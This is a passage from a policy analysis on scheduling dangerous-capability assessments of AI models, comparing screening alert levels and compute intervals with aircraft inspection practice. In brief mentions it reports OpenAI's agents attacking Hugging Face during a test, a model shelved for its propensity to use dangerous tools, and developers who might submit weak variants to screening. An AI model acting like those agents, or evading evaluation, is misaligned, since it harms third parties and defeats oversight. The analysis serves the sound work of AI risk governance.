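As with checkpoint alerts, a higher alert level means fewer needless assessments but more missed crossings. The allowance for noise is the easiest part of this trade-off. If the standard error of a score is 0.3 points, a score will be more than half a point too low about 5% of the time. With an allowance of a full point, noise would make the developer miss the alert only about once in 2,300 screenings. That extra protection is well worth holding the first full assessment 12 days earlier.

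Uncertainty about the threshold itself has a much larger effect. Nobody knows exactly which screening score corresponds to a dangerous capability. If the developer's best estimate is 110 but the true figure could be as low as 105, the developer needs to set the alert level at 102 to be safe. The first full assessment then happens four months earlier and will probably find that the model is below the threshold.

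The developer also has to decide what happens after a full assessment gives a reassuring result. A model that triggered an alert at 107 will usually score above 107 the next month, and the same rule would then require another full assessment. To avoid this, the developer can raise the alert level to 112 if the assessors conclude that the true threshold is closer to 115, but it should not raise the level just because the alerts have become inconvenient. If the assessors learn nothing about the threshold, the developer could switch to a change trigger and reassess after a further rise of a point or two.

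A developer should accept more needless assessments if it cannot correct a mistake after deployment. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, lists the reversibility of a deployment among the factors that can affect when assessments are needed. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore set a lower alert level than one that can withdraw the model the next day.

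### Jumps that outrun the safeguards

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects to schedules that depend on noticing a change, such as Google DeepMind's rule that a new version of a model needs a further risk assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It argues that by the time a company notices a jump, the jump may already be larger than the company's safeguards can handle. It prefers frequent, regular evaluations. For evaluation frequency, it gave Google DeepMind 10% and Magic 50%, because Magic reports its benchmark scores to its board every quarter. But it wanted Magic to take growth in effective compute into account as well.

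The objection applies to the worked example, where an alert level of 107 leaves room for only one month of ordinary growth between screenings. If a new training method took a model from 106 to 112 in a month, the next screening would detect the jump only after the model had passed the threshold.

One response is to use wider margins. For each alert level, the table shows the largest gain between two monthly screenings that the margin can absorb if growth then returns to normal. It also shows how many new models would fall between the alert level and the threshold if the developer released one every 28 days, Anthropic's average in the summer of 2026.

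| Alert level | Largest gain between screenings (points) | Equivalent in normal growth | Models between alert level and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 1.25 | 1 month | 2.6 |
| 104.5 | 3.75 | 3 months | 4.8 |
| 102 | 6.25 | 5 months | 7.0 |

If each new model above the alert level needs a full assessment, protecting against a jump worth five months of progress requires four to five extra assessments per threshold. That seems manageable for a large developer, though the specialists might not be able to keep up with an assessment every 28 days. No margin covers every possible jump, and past growth is a poor guide to how large the next one could be.

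Another reply is to add a backstop date, when a full assessment is due regardless of the screening scores. With a six-month backstop, a developer would carry out at least two full assessments a year, more than the 1.6 that a fourfold compute interval requires at ninefold annual growth. The developer would lose much of the saving that justified screening. A yearly backstop would require fewer full assessments, but a dangerous capability that the screening missed could go unnoticed for up to a year.

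A backstop is useful for catching dangerous skills that don't affect the screening score. It does little to address SaferAI's point about jumps, because monthly screening will normally find a jump before the backstop date. Both protections are worth having, but a developer that adopted only the backstop would still be exposed to sudden jumps.

SaferAI's preferred solution, a regular monthly test, also finds a jump only after it has happened, so it has little advantage over monthly screening. The objection is much stronger against a company that doesn't say how often it screens, as Google DeepMind didn't. A developer that wants protection against large jumps needs to have safeguards ready before they seem necessary. It can also screen each new model before internal deployment.

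### Cost and notice compared with compute intervals

Screening costs little. Without its $9,500 test, the earlier checkpoint suite would cost about $4,400 per run. Running it monthly would cost about $53,000 a year, less than 3% of the cost of the biology trial. Using ten times as much computing for better elicitation would raise the yearly cost to only about $530,000.

The larger saving comes from skipping full assessments while models are weak. A model line that starts at 80 points and gains 1.25 a month takes almost 22 months to reach an alert level of 107. In that time, a fourfold compute interval would require two full assessments at ninefold annual growth, and a two-stage design without a backstop would require none. In the 2.4 months it takes to get from 107 to the threshold of 110, the two-stage design might require full assessments of two or three new models, while the compute interval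 would require at most one. The two-stage design still makes better use of the same specialists, because they spend their time on the models most likely to be dangerous.

For company staff, the two approaches are about equally predictable. If the latest score is 100 and models improve by 1.25 points a month, the alert should come in 5.6 months. If growth could be anywhere between 1 and 1.5 points a month, it should come in 4.7 to 7 months. Staff can narrow that range as new scores come in, although a sudden jump in scores could trigger the alert earlier without warning. Under METR's template, a company also forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed the limits, which gives it an estimate before a training run begins.

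GovAI points out that many triggers are visible only inside the company, so outside evaluators depend on the developer to report them accurately and on time, and the two may disagree about whether a trigger calls for a new review. Fixed review dates avoid these problems, but GovAI notes that a developer can use the advance notice to choose which documents to show or to influence how staff behave.

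A developer could give evaluators more notice by publishing its alert level and telling them when a model comes within a few points of it. In the worked example, a notice at 104.5 would give them about two months to find specialists before the alert at 107. An evaluator with access to the raw scores could check that the developer sent the notice on time. Microsoft could not offer this under its current framework, which has no published numerical alert level.

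## Whether general benchmark scores track dangerous capabilities

Microsoft uses general benchmarks to decide which models need a deeper assessment. This approach works only if a model's general scores rise before, or at the same time as, its dangerous abilities.

Studies of past models mostly support the assumption that general benchmark scores track dangerous capabilities. But they are better at ranking models that are far apart in capability than at showing, to within a few months, how close a new model is to a threshold.

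### The 2024 correlations

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted averages of the scores that best separate the models. The top average captured nearly 80% of the variation, and within each family it rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. With the top few averages, they could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only data from weaker models. Programming skill mattered most for that prediction.

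Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied the same method to dangerous knowledge. They calculated a general score for each of 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks, then compared it with the model's results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means that two measures put the models in exactly the same order. (The paper reports them as negative numbers because it counts a low score as safer.)

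| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These figures are high compared with the average correlation among ordinary capability benchmarks, which was only about 0.68. But training compute predicted hazardous knowledge just as well as the general score did, so for these models a benchmark trigger would have had no clear advantage over a compute interval. A benchmark trigger should have a larger advantage now that developers get more of a model's ability from post-training.

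### Newer studies and the problem of range

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) checked six forecasting methods against 38 past models. They then used a model's release date to predict its general rating, and the rating to predict its scores on three agent benchmarks, including the Cybench hacking exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, they forecast that at the start of 2026 agents with little elicitation would score 54% and the best agents 87%. So even if general progress is predictable, an agent's forecast score can vary by 33 points depending on how much work has gone into the agent.

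Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single general index. It finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 across categories. For autonomy, the link to the index looks close. When the index launched, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, near the four months that others have measured directly. The median single benchmark explained 62% of the variation in time horizons, less than the index did, according to chrisg777's summary of Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The benchmarks that did better than the index each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so their advantage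 was probably noise.

All these correlations depend heavily on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI points out that METR's data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Suppose a model's cybersecurity score equals its general score plus or minus a typical deviation of five points. Across models spread evenly between 100 and 150 on the general index, the correlation is

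√(208 / (208 + 25)) = 0.94

where 208 is the variance of the general scores and 25 is the variance of the deviations. Among current models spread between 150 and 160, the variance of the general scores is only 8.3, and the correlation falls to 0.5. The deviations are the same size in both cases. At 14 points a year, five points is more than four months of progress, and about one model in 20 would deviate by more than eight months. A developer setting an alert level needs to know the size of these deviations, which a correlation doesn't reveal.

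### Models trained for one domain

A high correlation is also weak evidence about models trained for one purpose. Benchmark scores have risen together largely because developers used more compute and broader data, which improved most skills at once. Fine-tuning a model on virology papers could raise its biology score without changing its other scores.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that found something like this separation. One general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results, and a separate factor combined reading and writing with domain-specific knowledge. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a smaller second dimension of borderline statistical significance. Along this dimension, models that are good at agentic tasks tend to be weak at vision and mathematics,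 neither of which a hacking agent needs to be good at.

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. For example, it scores DeepSeek Coder 33B, which was built specifically for programming, at 95.6, and Yi-34B, a general model of similar size released on the same day in November 2023, at 117.0. The gap is equivalent to about 18 months of progress at the current rate.

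Microsoft's screening would offer some protection against a model specialized in coding, because it assesses software engineering separately, but it has no separate assessment for biology. Microsoft's rule for fine-tuned models also applies only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original compute, and a developer could presumably teach a model a great deal of virology with much less. For such specialized models, the type of training data is a better trigger for reassessment than any general score.

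### Biology scores that rose too early

In biology, benchmark scores rose well before anyone could show that models had become dangerous. The AI Security Institute reports that leading models have far surpassed its PhD-level baseline of 38% on biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI models did no better at the core laboratory steps than those without. The trial was too small to rule out a real effect, but it is evidence against treating a high score on biology questions as a sign that a model has crossed the threshold for dangerous capability.

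An early indicator is safer than a late one, but soon every new model scores above the alert level, and the screening evaluation no longer helps a developer decide which models to assess.

Measures within the same exercise can also give conflicting results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's November 2026 account of expert teams working on biology projects with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reassessment trigger based on feasibility might not have registered any change, even though the estimated time saved rose by nearly 80%. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its higher biological threshold. Zvi agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision.

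How much a model knows is also a poor predictor of whether it will answer harmful requests. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and found that models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted such requests. External filters silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests to some models. A tester using the public version could easily mistake the missing answers for a lack of ability, so screening should take place without the filters.

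*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether models choose to use dangerous tools, finds that this tendency is largely unrelated to general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the study, had one of the highest propensity scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, scored much lower. A general benchmark therefore wouldn't have revealed the behavior that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

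### When cybersecurity ran ahead

The best-documented case of a dangerous capability advancing faster than its earlier trend is from spring 2026. In February, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. A later version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other.

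Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Meanwhile, the best score on the general index kept rising in a straight line.

The data can't fully establish that progress in cybersecurity sped up while progress in general ability did not. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and it lists no score for Mythos Preview, so it can't show whether that model was also unusually strong in general. The cybersecurity index can show a single jump but not a lasting difference in pace, because Epoch AI scales it to rise as fast as the general one. The institute doesn't know whether it saw an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster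 one.

Claude Fable 5, a related model, allows a rough check of whether Mythos Preview was as far ahead in general ability as in cybersecurity. If Mythos Preview had been seven months ahead in both, it would have scored about 167 on the general index in April. Fable 5, which came out in June, scored 162.5. It shares a base model with Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. This suggests that Mythos Preview's jump was larger in cybersecurity than in general ability. However, Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to a weaker model, which may have lowered its score.

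The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, rejects the idea of a jump and says that the cyber capabilities of current models follow a longstanding trendline. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since a model can be seven months ahead of a trend that was already steep. But a seven-month error is serious for a developer with a one-month margin. In the earlier example, where models gained 1.25 points a month, the developer would have to lower the alert level from 107 to 98.25 to allow for it. With a release every 28 days, about ten models would then fall between the alert level and the threshold, instead of two or three.

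"Cybersecurity" is also too broad a category. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit development, the turning of a known software flaw into a working attack. It is much less sure that there was a similar jump in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have found more because they searched more. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

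General benchmark scores often agree with cybersecurity scores. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer ones. Its general index score of 152.0 falls between Opus 4.6's 155.0 and Opus 4.5's 150.0. A developer could reasonably use a general score to estimate which earlier models match the cybersecurity capabilities of a model like this one, which trails the frontier by several months. Cases where the two kinds of score disagree matter more for a model at the frontier, because it has no stronger predecessor to compare it with.

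### How long a benchmark lasts

Even a benchmark that tracks danger well can quickly stop being useful as scores rise. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from the original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% at its launch in March 2026 and 62.7% in September.

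Microsoft wants benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. To estimate how long these two would have qualified, assume that the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise at a steady rate. This gives the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses in its index. On FrontierMath, the log-odds rose from −2.94 to 3.71 in 14 months, or 0.475 a month. A score of 70% corresponds to 0.85, so the time to reach it is

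(0.85 + 2.94) / 0.475 = 8.0 months

| Benchmark | Months from first score to 70% | Months from 40% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

The corrections to FrontierMath make little difference to the first estimate, which would fall only to about 7.4 months even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to solve. But both cases are unusually fast, and Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

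Microsoft's framework requires screening at least every six months, so either benchmark might have stayed useful for only one or two scheduled rounds. If a developer had adopted one when the best models already scored 40%, it could have become saturated before the next round. Whether a benchmark is still useful also depends on how the model is run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but on the same day it saturated the benchmark at 99.9% when run with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing long inputs.

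Some tests take longer to saturate, but they tend to cost more to run. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was still 53.3% in June 2026, when one run with Fable 5 cost about $2,200, The Decoder reports. The best model solved 56% of the MirrorCode benchmark, but a single run of one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That task would be impractical for weekly screening.

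Saturated benchmarks also hide jumps in capability. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum, so the models looked about equal until harder tests came out. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was in fact close to GPT-5.5. Time horizons have the same problem. METR calls its values above 16 hours unreliable, and the AI Security Institute's longest cybersecurity task takes an expert 12 hours. The institute could calculate a time horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because the models succeeded too often without that limit.

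A combined index stays useful longer than a single benchmark because new tests can replace saturated ones, and it covers a wider range of ability than most single benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty is precise over a narrow range, while one with questions of widely varying difficulty covers a wider range but gives noisier results. But an index's old scores can shift slightly whenever its maintainers add data. A developer could avoid arguments about this by tying its alert level to a particular older model's score, so that the two shift together.

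### Gaming a public score

Anyone can train on a public benchmark, sometimes by accident. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that leading models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. It also warns that companies may publish only their most flattering results, which is one reason it runs its own tests.

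A company can also submit a version of its model that users never get. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not to the model Meta had released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and Meta replied that it experiments with all types of custom variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Pimpale and colleagues had used ratings from the same site as the middle step of their forecasts.

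Meta had a reason to want a high score, but a company that wants to avoid a full assessment has a reason to want a low one and could pick the weakest of 27 variants for screening. This would be awkward with general benchmarks because customers look at the same scores. A developer that reported 60% to its safety committee and advertised 75% would have to explain the difference. Tests of dangerous capabilities lack this commercial check, since no reputable company advertises how well its model helps with nerve agents. These tests should still track the danger better than general ones, but an outside evaluator will need to run some of them.

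In some respects, compute estimates leave developers more discretion than benchmark scores do. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they have little information about the compute used to train it. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, one commenter notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Even Microsoft has a fallback, a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ operations, for fine-tuning another company's model without knowing how much compute went into it.

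Raw compute has the advantage that training on leaked test questions barely changes it. Anthropic inferred effective compute from test results, so that measure lacked this advantage.

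## How aircraft inspection intervals are set

An aircraft deteriorates in several ways at once, so maintenance planners set inspection intervals in flight hours, flight cycles and calendar time. Flight hours track wear on parts that run throughout a flight, such as pumps and engine bearings. A flight cycle is one takeoff and landing, which strains the landing gear and the engines. On an airliner, the cabin is also pressurised and depressurised in each cycle, which gradually cracks the metal skin. Calendar time tracks corrosion, which continues even when the aircraft is on the ground.

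An AI developer can similarly choose to measure the interval between assessments in compute, months or points on a screening evaluation. Aviation has decades of experience combining such measures, including some serious mistakes.

### Two clocks for small aircraft

*§ 91.409 Inspections*, in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), sets the US rule for small aircraft. With some exceptions, nobody may fly an aircraft that hasn't passed an annual inspection within the past 12 calendar months. If the operator carries passengers for hire or provides the aircraft for paid flying lessons, the aircraft also needs an inspection within the past 100 flight hours.

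An inspection is due after 100 flight hours or one year, whichever comes first. An aircraft that flies for hire 20 hours a month reaches 100 hours in five months, before its annual inspection is due. One that flies five hours a month would take 20 months, so its annual inspection comes first. That inspection also satisfies the 100-hour rule, so the aircraft needs only one inspection a year. Both inspections cover the same items, which are listed in eCFR's *Appendix D to Part 43*.

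The operator may exceed the 100 hours by up to 10, but only to fly to a place that can do the inspection, and the extra hours come off the next interval. If an aircraft arrives after 107 hours, its next inspection is due 93 hours later. According to a legal interpretation from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a flying school violates this rule if it sends an aircraft with 0.2 hours left on a 1.5-hour local lesson, even if it inspects the aircraft as soon as it returns, because the purpose of the flight is to teach a student, not to reach the inspection.

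Operators of larger aircraft choose from several types of inspection programme. If they switch, they must count the hours, cycles and calendar time accumulated under the old programme when calculating the new due dates. Otherwise, they could postpone an inspection by switching shortly before it was due.

### Why hours misled Aloha Airlines

On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The decompression killed a flight attendant and seriously injured eight other people. According to the FAA's *Aloha Airlines Flight 243, N73711*, the aircraft had flown 89,680 flight cycles in 35,496 hours, an average of about 24 minutes per flight between the Hawaiian islands.

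Aloha carried out a D check, the heaviest structural inspection, every 15,000 flight hours. Boeing recommended one every 20,000, but Aloha's schedule was less cautious than this comparison suggests. In a letter to the airline, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1989) pointed out that Boeing had assumed about 1.5 cycles an hour, while Aloha's aircraft flew about three.

| | Boeing's assumption | Aloha's practice |
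|---|---|---|
| Flight hours between D checks | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Cycles per hour | 1.5 | 3 |
| Cycles between D checks | 30,000 | 45,000 |

Aloha's shorter interval therefore allowed 50% more cycles, and cycles largely determine how quickly a pressurised fuselage cracks. To stay within 30,000 cycles, the airline would have needed a D check every 10,000 hours. Some of its flights were too short to pressurise the cabin fully, but the NTSB found that the count was still high after adjusting for this. It concluded that operators with short flights should have a limit on cycles between inspections, and operators that fly few hours should have a calendar limit.

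Calendar time also mattered at Aloha, which took eight years to complete a D check cycle. The NTSB considered that too long to catch corrosion early. Corrosion and fatigue also made each other worse. On early 737s, glue was meant to carry much of the load where two panels of skin overlapped. When the glue failed, moisture got in and corroded the joint, and the load shifted to the rivets, where cracks formed. A limit on flight cycles that assumed an intact joint would therefore have been too high.

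NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, also criticises Aloha for dividing the D check into 52 packages. Staff inspected small areas at a time, often overnight before a flight the next morning. This prevented anyone from assessing the condition of the whole aircraft. The rule for small aircraft allows an owner to divide up an inspection, but requires a complete one within 12 calendar months. Inspecting several components in detail doesn't count as a complete inspection.

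Better intervals alone might not have prevented the accident. In November 1987, Aloha's inspectors examined a different joint on the same aircraft and repaired some cracks. From marks in the metal, investigators worked out that five other cracks in that joint were already about 0.09 to 0.13 inches long at the time. The inspectors could reliably detect cracks over 0.08 inches with an eddy current test, which uses electric currents to find flaws in metal, so they had either not done the test or done it badly. The NTSB noted that they had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets, and that people who repeatedly find no defects start to expect none.

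The FAA had ordered inspections of only one pair of joints, although Boeing's bulletin covered several others, including the one that probably failed first. A test suite for AI models has the same weakness if it omits a dangerous skill.

### The time between the first sign and failure

For some parts, inspectors can measure damage directly instead of estimating it from use. In this approach, called condition-based inspection, they check the part at regular intervals and repair or replace it only if its condition has fallen below a set standard. The interval must be shorter than the time the part takes to go from the first detectable sign of damage to failure. Otherwise, a part could pass one inspection and fail before the next.

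Suppose a crack becomes detectable after 10,000 cycles and reaches its critical length, at which the part can fail, after 16,000. To allow for missed cracks, the planner divides the 6,000 cycles between those points by three:

(16,000 − 10,000) / 3 = 2,000 cycles

With an inspection every 2,000 cycles, inspectors get three chances to find the crack. If each inspection independently has an 80% chance of finding it, they will miss it all three times in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). With one inspection every 6,000 cycles, they would miss it 20% of the time. But misses are often not independent. At Aloha, two inspectors had looked at the joint separately, and neither found the remaining cracks.

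It also matters whether the interval is measured in hours or cycles. At 1.5 cycles an hour, 2,000 cycles take about 1,333 hours. If an airline with three cycles an hour used the same 1,333-hour interval, its aircraft would fly 4,000 cycles between inspections, and there would be only one inspection before some cracks became critical.

The interval can also change with the condition of the part. In the 1970s, mechanics first inspected certain vanes in a Boeing 747 engine after 600 hours. Depending on how much damage they found, the next inspection was due in 600, 200, 75 or 30 hours. The 30-hour interval could be used only once, to let the airline fly the aircraft back for repair.

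This method works only if the damage can be detected early enough and then grows at a fairly steady rate. On the Aloha aircraft, many small cracks probably linked up suddenly into a large one. An inspector who planned around the slow growth of a single crack would have expected far more warning. After the accident, the FAA required manufacturers of new designs to show through full-scale fatigue tests that such widespread damage would not occur within the aircraft's design life.

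### What Nowlan and Heap found

Airlines once assumed that mechanical parts wear out with age, so more frequent overhauls would make an aircraft safer. Staff overhaul a part by taking it out of service and rebuilding it, even if it shows no damage. In 1978 Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap published a study for the US Department of Defense that contradicted this assumption. They used United Airlines' records to calculate the chance that many aircraft components would fail in the next period of use, given their age.

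| How the chance of failure changes with age | Share of components |
|---|---|
| Rises sharply after a certain age | 6% |
| Rises gradually, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Settles at a roughly constant level | 89% |

An age limit can't make parts in the last group more reliable, because old parts are no more likely to fail than those of medium age. Many complex parts are most likely to fail just after installation or overhaul, so overhauling them more often can cause more failures. Complex parts can fail in many ways, each at a different typical age, so their failures usually don't cluster around a single age.

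Even when scheduled overhauls prevent failures, they may cost more than they save. Without an age limit, the JT8D-7 engine on the Boeing 737 failed 552 times per million flight hours. An overhaul every 2,000 hours would have cut this to 416 failures but added 302 scheduled overhauls. The airline would have had 136 fewer failures but 166 more workshop visits in total.

Airlines acted on findings like these before 1978. The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8 scheduled overhauls for 339 items, while the programme for the later and larger DC-10 scheduled them for seven.

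However, a condition-monitoring specialist warns in Reliamag's *Rethinking Maintenance* that the 89% figure comes from aircraft components and is dangerously misleading if applied to all equipment. The figure is also a share of components, so it doesn't reflect how much harm their failures cause. Tyres, brake pads and all parts of an aircraft's structure, such as the Aloha fuselage, do wear out with age, and a fixed limit on their cycles can prevent a disaster. The study is an argument against routine overhauls of complex parts, but not against regular inspections.

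### How MSG-3 chooses tasks

Airlines now plan maintenance for new aircraft with a procedure called MSG-3, named after the Maintenance Steering Group that developed it. Working groups of manufacturers, airlines and regulators consider how each important part could fail, whether the crew would notice, and whether the failure could endanger the aircraft, either alone or combined with another.

The group then looks for a maintenance task that would work against that kind of failure. Staff might lubricate the part, inspect it for damage, test whether a backup system still works, or restore or replace the part at a fixed age. If a failure could endanger the aircraft and no task reduces the risk enough, the manufacturer has to redesign the part. If a failure would only cost money, the group chooses a task only if it costs less than the failures it prevents.

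The first intervals are conservative because nobody has operated the aircraft yet. Airlines record what their inspections find and can ask the regulator for longer intervals if the parts remain in good condition. Poor results can shorten an interval. United Airlines needed 66,000 labour hours of major structural inspections on the Boeing 747 to reach an interval of 20,000 flight hours. Under older policies, it had needed over 4 million labour hours to reach the same interval on the DC-8.

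Evidence for an inspection interval has to come from aircraft used in a similar way. A good record on long flights doesn't justify the same number of hours between inspections on short ones. Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Mechanics Bulletin* (1990) describes a proposal to require modifications to 737s at around 75,000 flights but to 747s at around 20,000, because 737s make many more flights a day.

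### The same clocks for AI

The clocks used to schedule aircraft inspections have rough equivalents in AI development. Compute measures how much training has gone into a model, as flight hours and cycles measure how much an aircraft has flown. Calendar time is counted in months, and a screening score measures a model's current condition.

| Clock | Aircraft | AI models | What the AI version can miss |
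|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | Flight hours or cycles | Growth in compute | Gains from post-training and new tools |
| Calendar | Months since the last inspection | Months since the last full assessment | A change in the pace of progress |
| Condition | Length of a crack | Screening score | Skills the screening doesn't cover |

Aloha's mistake is relevant to compute intervals because a smaller interval is not safer if it counts the wrong thing. Suppose one developer reassesses its models at every fourfold increase in compute, but post-training adds the equivalent of another fourfold increase that isn't counted. Its models then gain the equivalent of a 16-fold increase (4 × 4) between assessments. A second developer reassesses at every sixfold increase, using a measure that captures all the progress. Its rule looks less strict, but its models gain much less between assessments.

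The method for cracks also suggests that monthly screening, as in the earlier example, is too infrequent. In that example, a model takes 2.4 months to get from the alert level to the threshold, and the full assessment takes one month, which leaves 1.4 months to detect the change. Dividing that by three, as with the crack, gives a screening interval of about two weeks. If progress were twice as fast, only 0.2 months would be left, and the developer would have to screen every two days. Lowering the alert level would then be more practical than screening more often.

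### Too few failures to learn from

Airlines can use inspection results from a whole fleet. If 300 similar parts reach an inspection and none shows damage, the true rate of damage is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence, if the parts are independent). If an AI developer carries out four full assessments and none finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 53% on the rate of crossings. Four clean results therefore provide very little evidence about whether a longer interval would be safe.

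Running more copies of a model doesn't solve this, because the copies all have the same weights, whereas engines of the same type differ slightly and experience different stresses. A million copies can show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, but they don't provide a million independent tests of whether it can help someone build a weapon.

Testing in simulated conditions partly solves the problem of failures that are too dangerous to learn from in service. Manufacturers test samples of parts such as engine disks until they fail, then divide the average life by a large factor, sometimes three or four, to set the age at which airlines must discard the part. After the Aloha accident, the NTSB also recommended testing new airliner designs to at least twice their expected service life.

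A developer could similarly test a model under conditions its users won't reach for another year, with far more inference compute, better tools and specialist fine-tuning. If the model stayed below the threshold even then, the developer would have a much better reason to wait six months before the next full assessment. This would be expensive, and the developer would still have to guess how much users' methods might improve.

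### Cracks don't react to inspectors

Engineers can estimate a crack's growth rate from its length, the metal and the load. After the Aloha accident, investigators worked out from marks in the metal that five of the remaining cracks had grown by less than 0.02 inches in 2,624 cycles. No comparable law exists for dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute had a trend for cybersecurity, but the strongest models substantially exceeded it within months.

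Measuring a crack also doesn't change it, so an inspector can use the same eddy current test on the same joint for 20 years, whereas an AI developer has to keep replacing its tests, even the held-out ones.

Inspections can cause harm in both aviation and AI. A newly overhauled part may fail because of a workshop mistake, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Nowlan and Heap's finding about overhauls therefore supports one argument for running fewer full assessments of AI models. But it doesn't support waiting longer between question-and-answer tests, which carry little of this risk.

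### What a repair resets

When mechanics replace a cracked part, the aircraft regains its original strength and the interval can start again. A full assessment doesn't move a model away from a capability threshold. If a model is a factor of three below the threshold in effective compute when the assessment ends, its successors start from there. Equal intervals make sense for a part that returns to the same condition. Like the engine vanes, however, a line of improving models needs shorter intervals as it approaches a threshold.

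Airlines and AI developers also have different incentives. An airline may want to avoid the cost of inspections, but it doesn't want its aircraft to crack. An AI developer wants its models to become more capable, and the same improvement can make a model both more valuable and more dangerous.

Aircraft maintenance is a closer match for an AI developer's safeguards, which can break or wear out. Users find new jailbreaks, and a software change can disconnect a filter without anyone noticing. In aviation, a system that could fail without the crew noticing requires scheduled tests, because an unnoticed failure leaves the aircraft exposed to a second one. If two systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a flight, both will fail on one flight in 10,000. If one has already failed unnoticed, the chance of having neither working rises to one in 100. Some airlines therefore had crews or mechanics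 test the engine fire warning system before every flight.

The 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers was a hidden failure of this kind. A developer could send a harmless test request, which the classifier should block, through every route to its models each day. This would cost almost nothing and could have exposed the gap within a day if the list of routes included the one contractors used.

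### Late inspections and longer intervals

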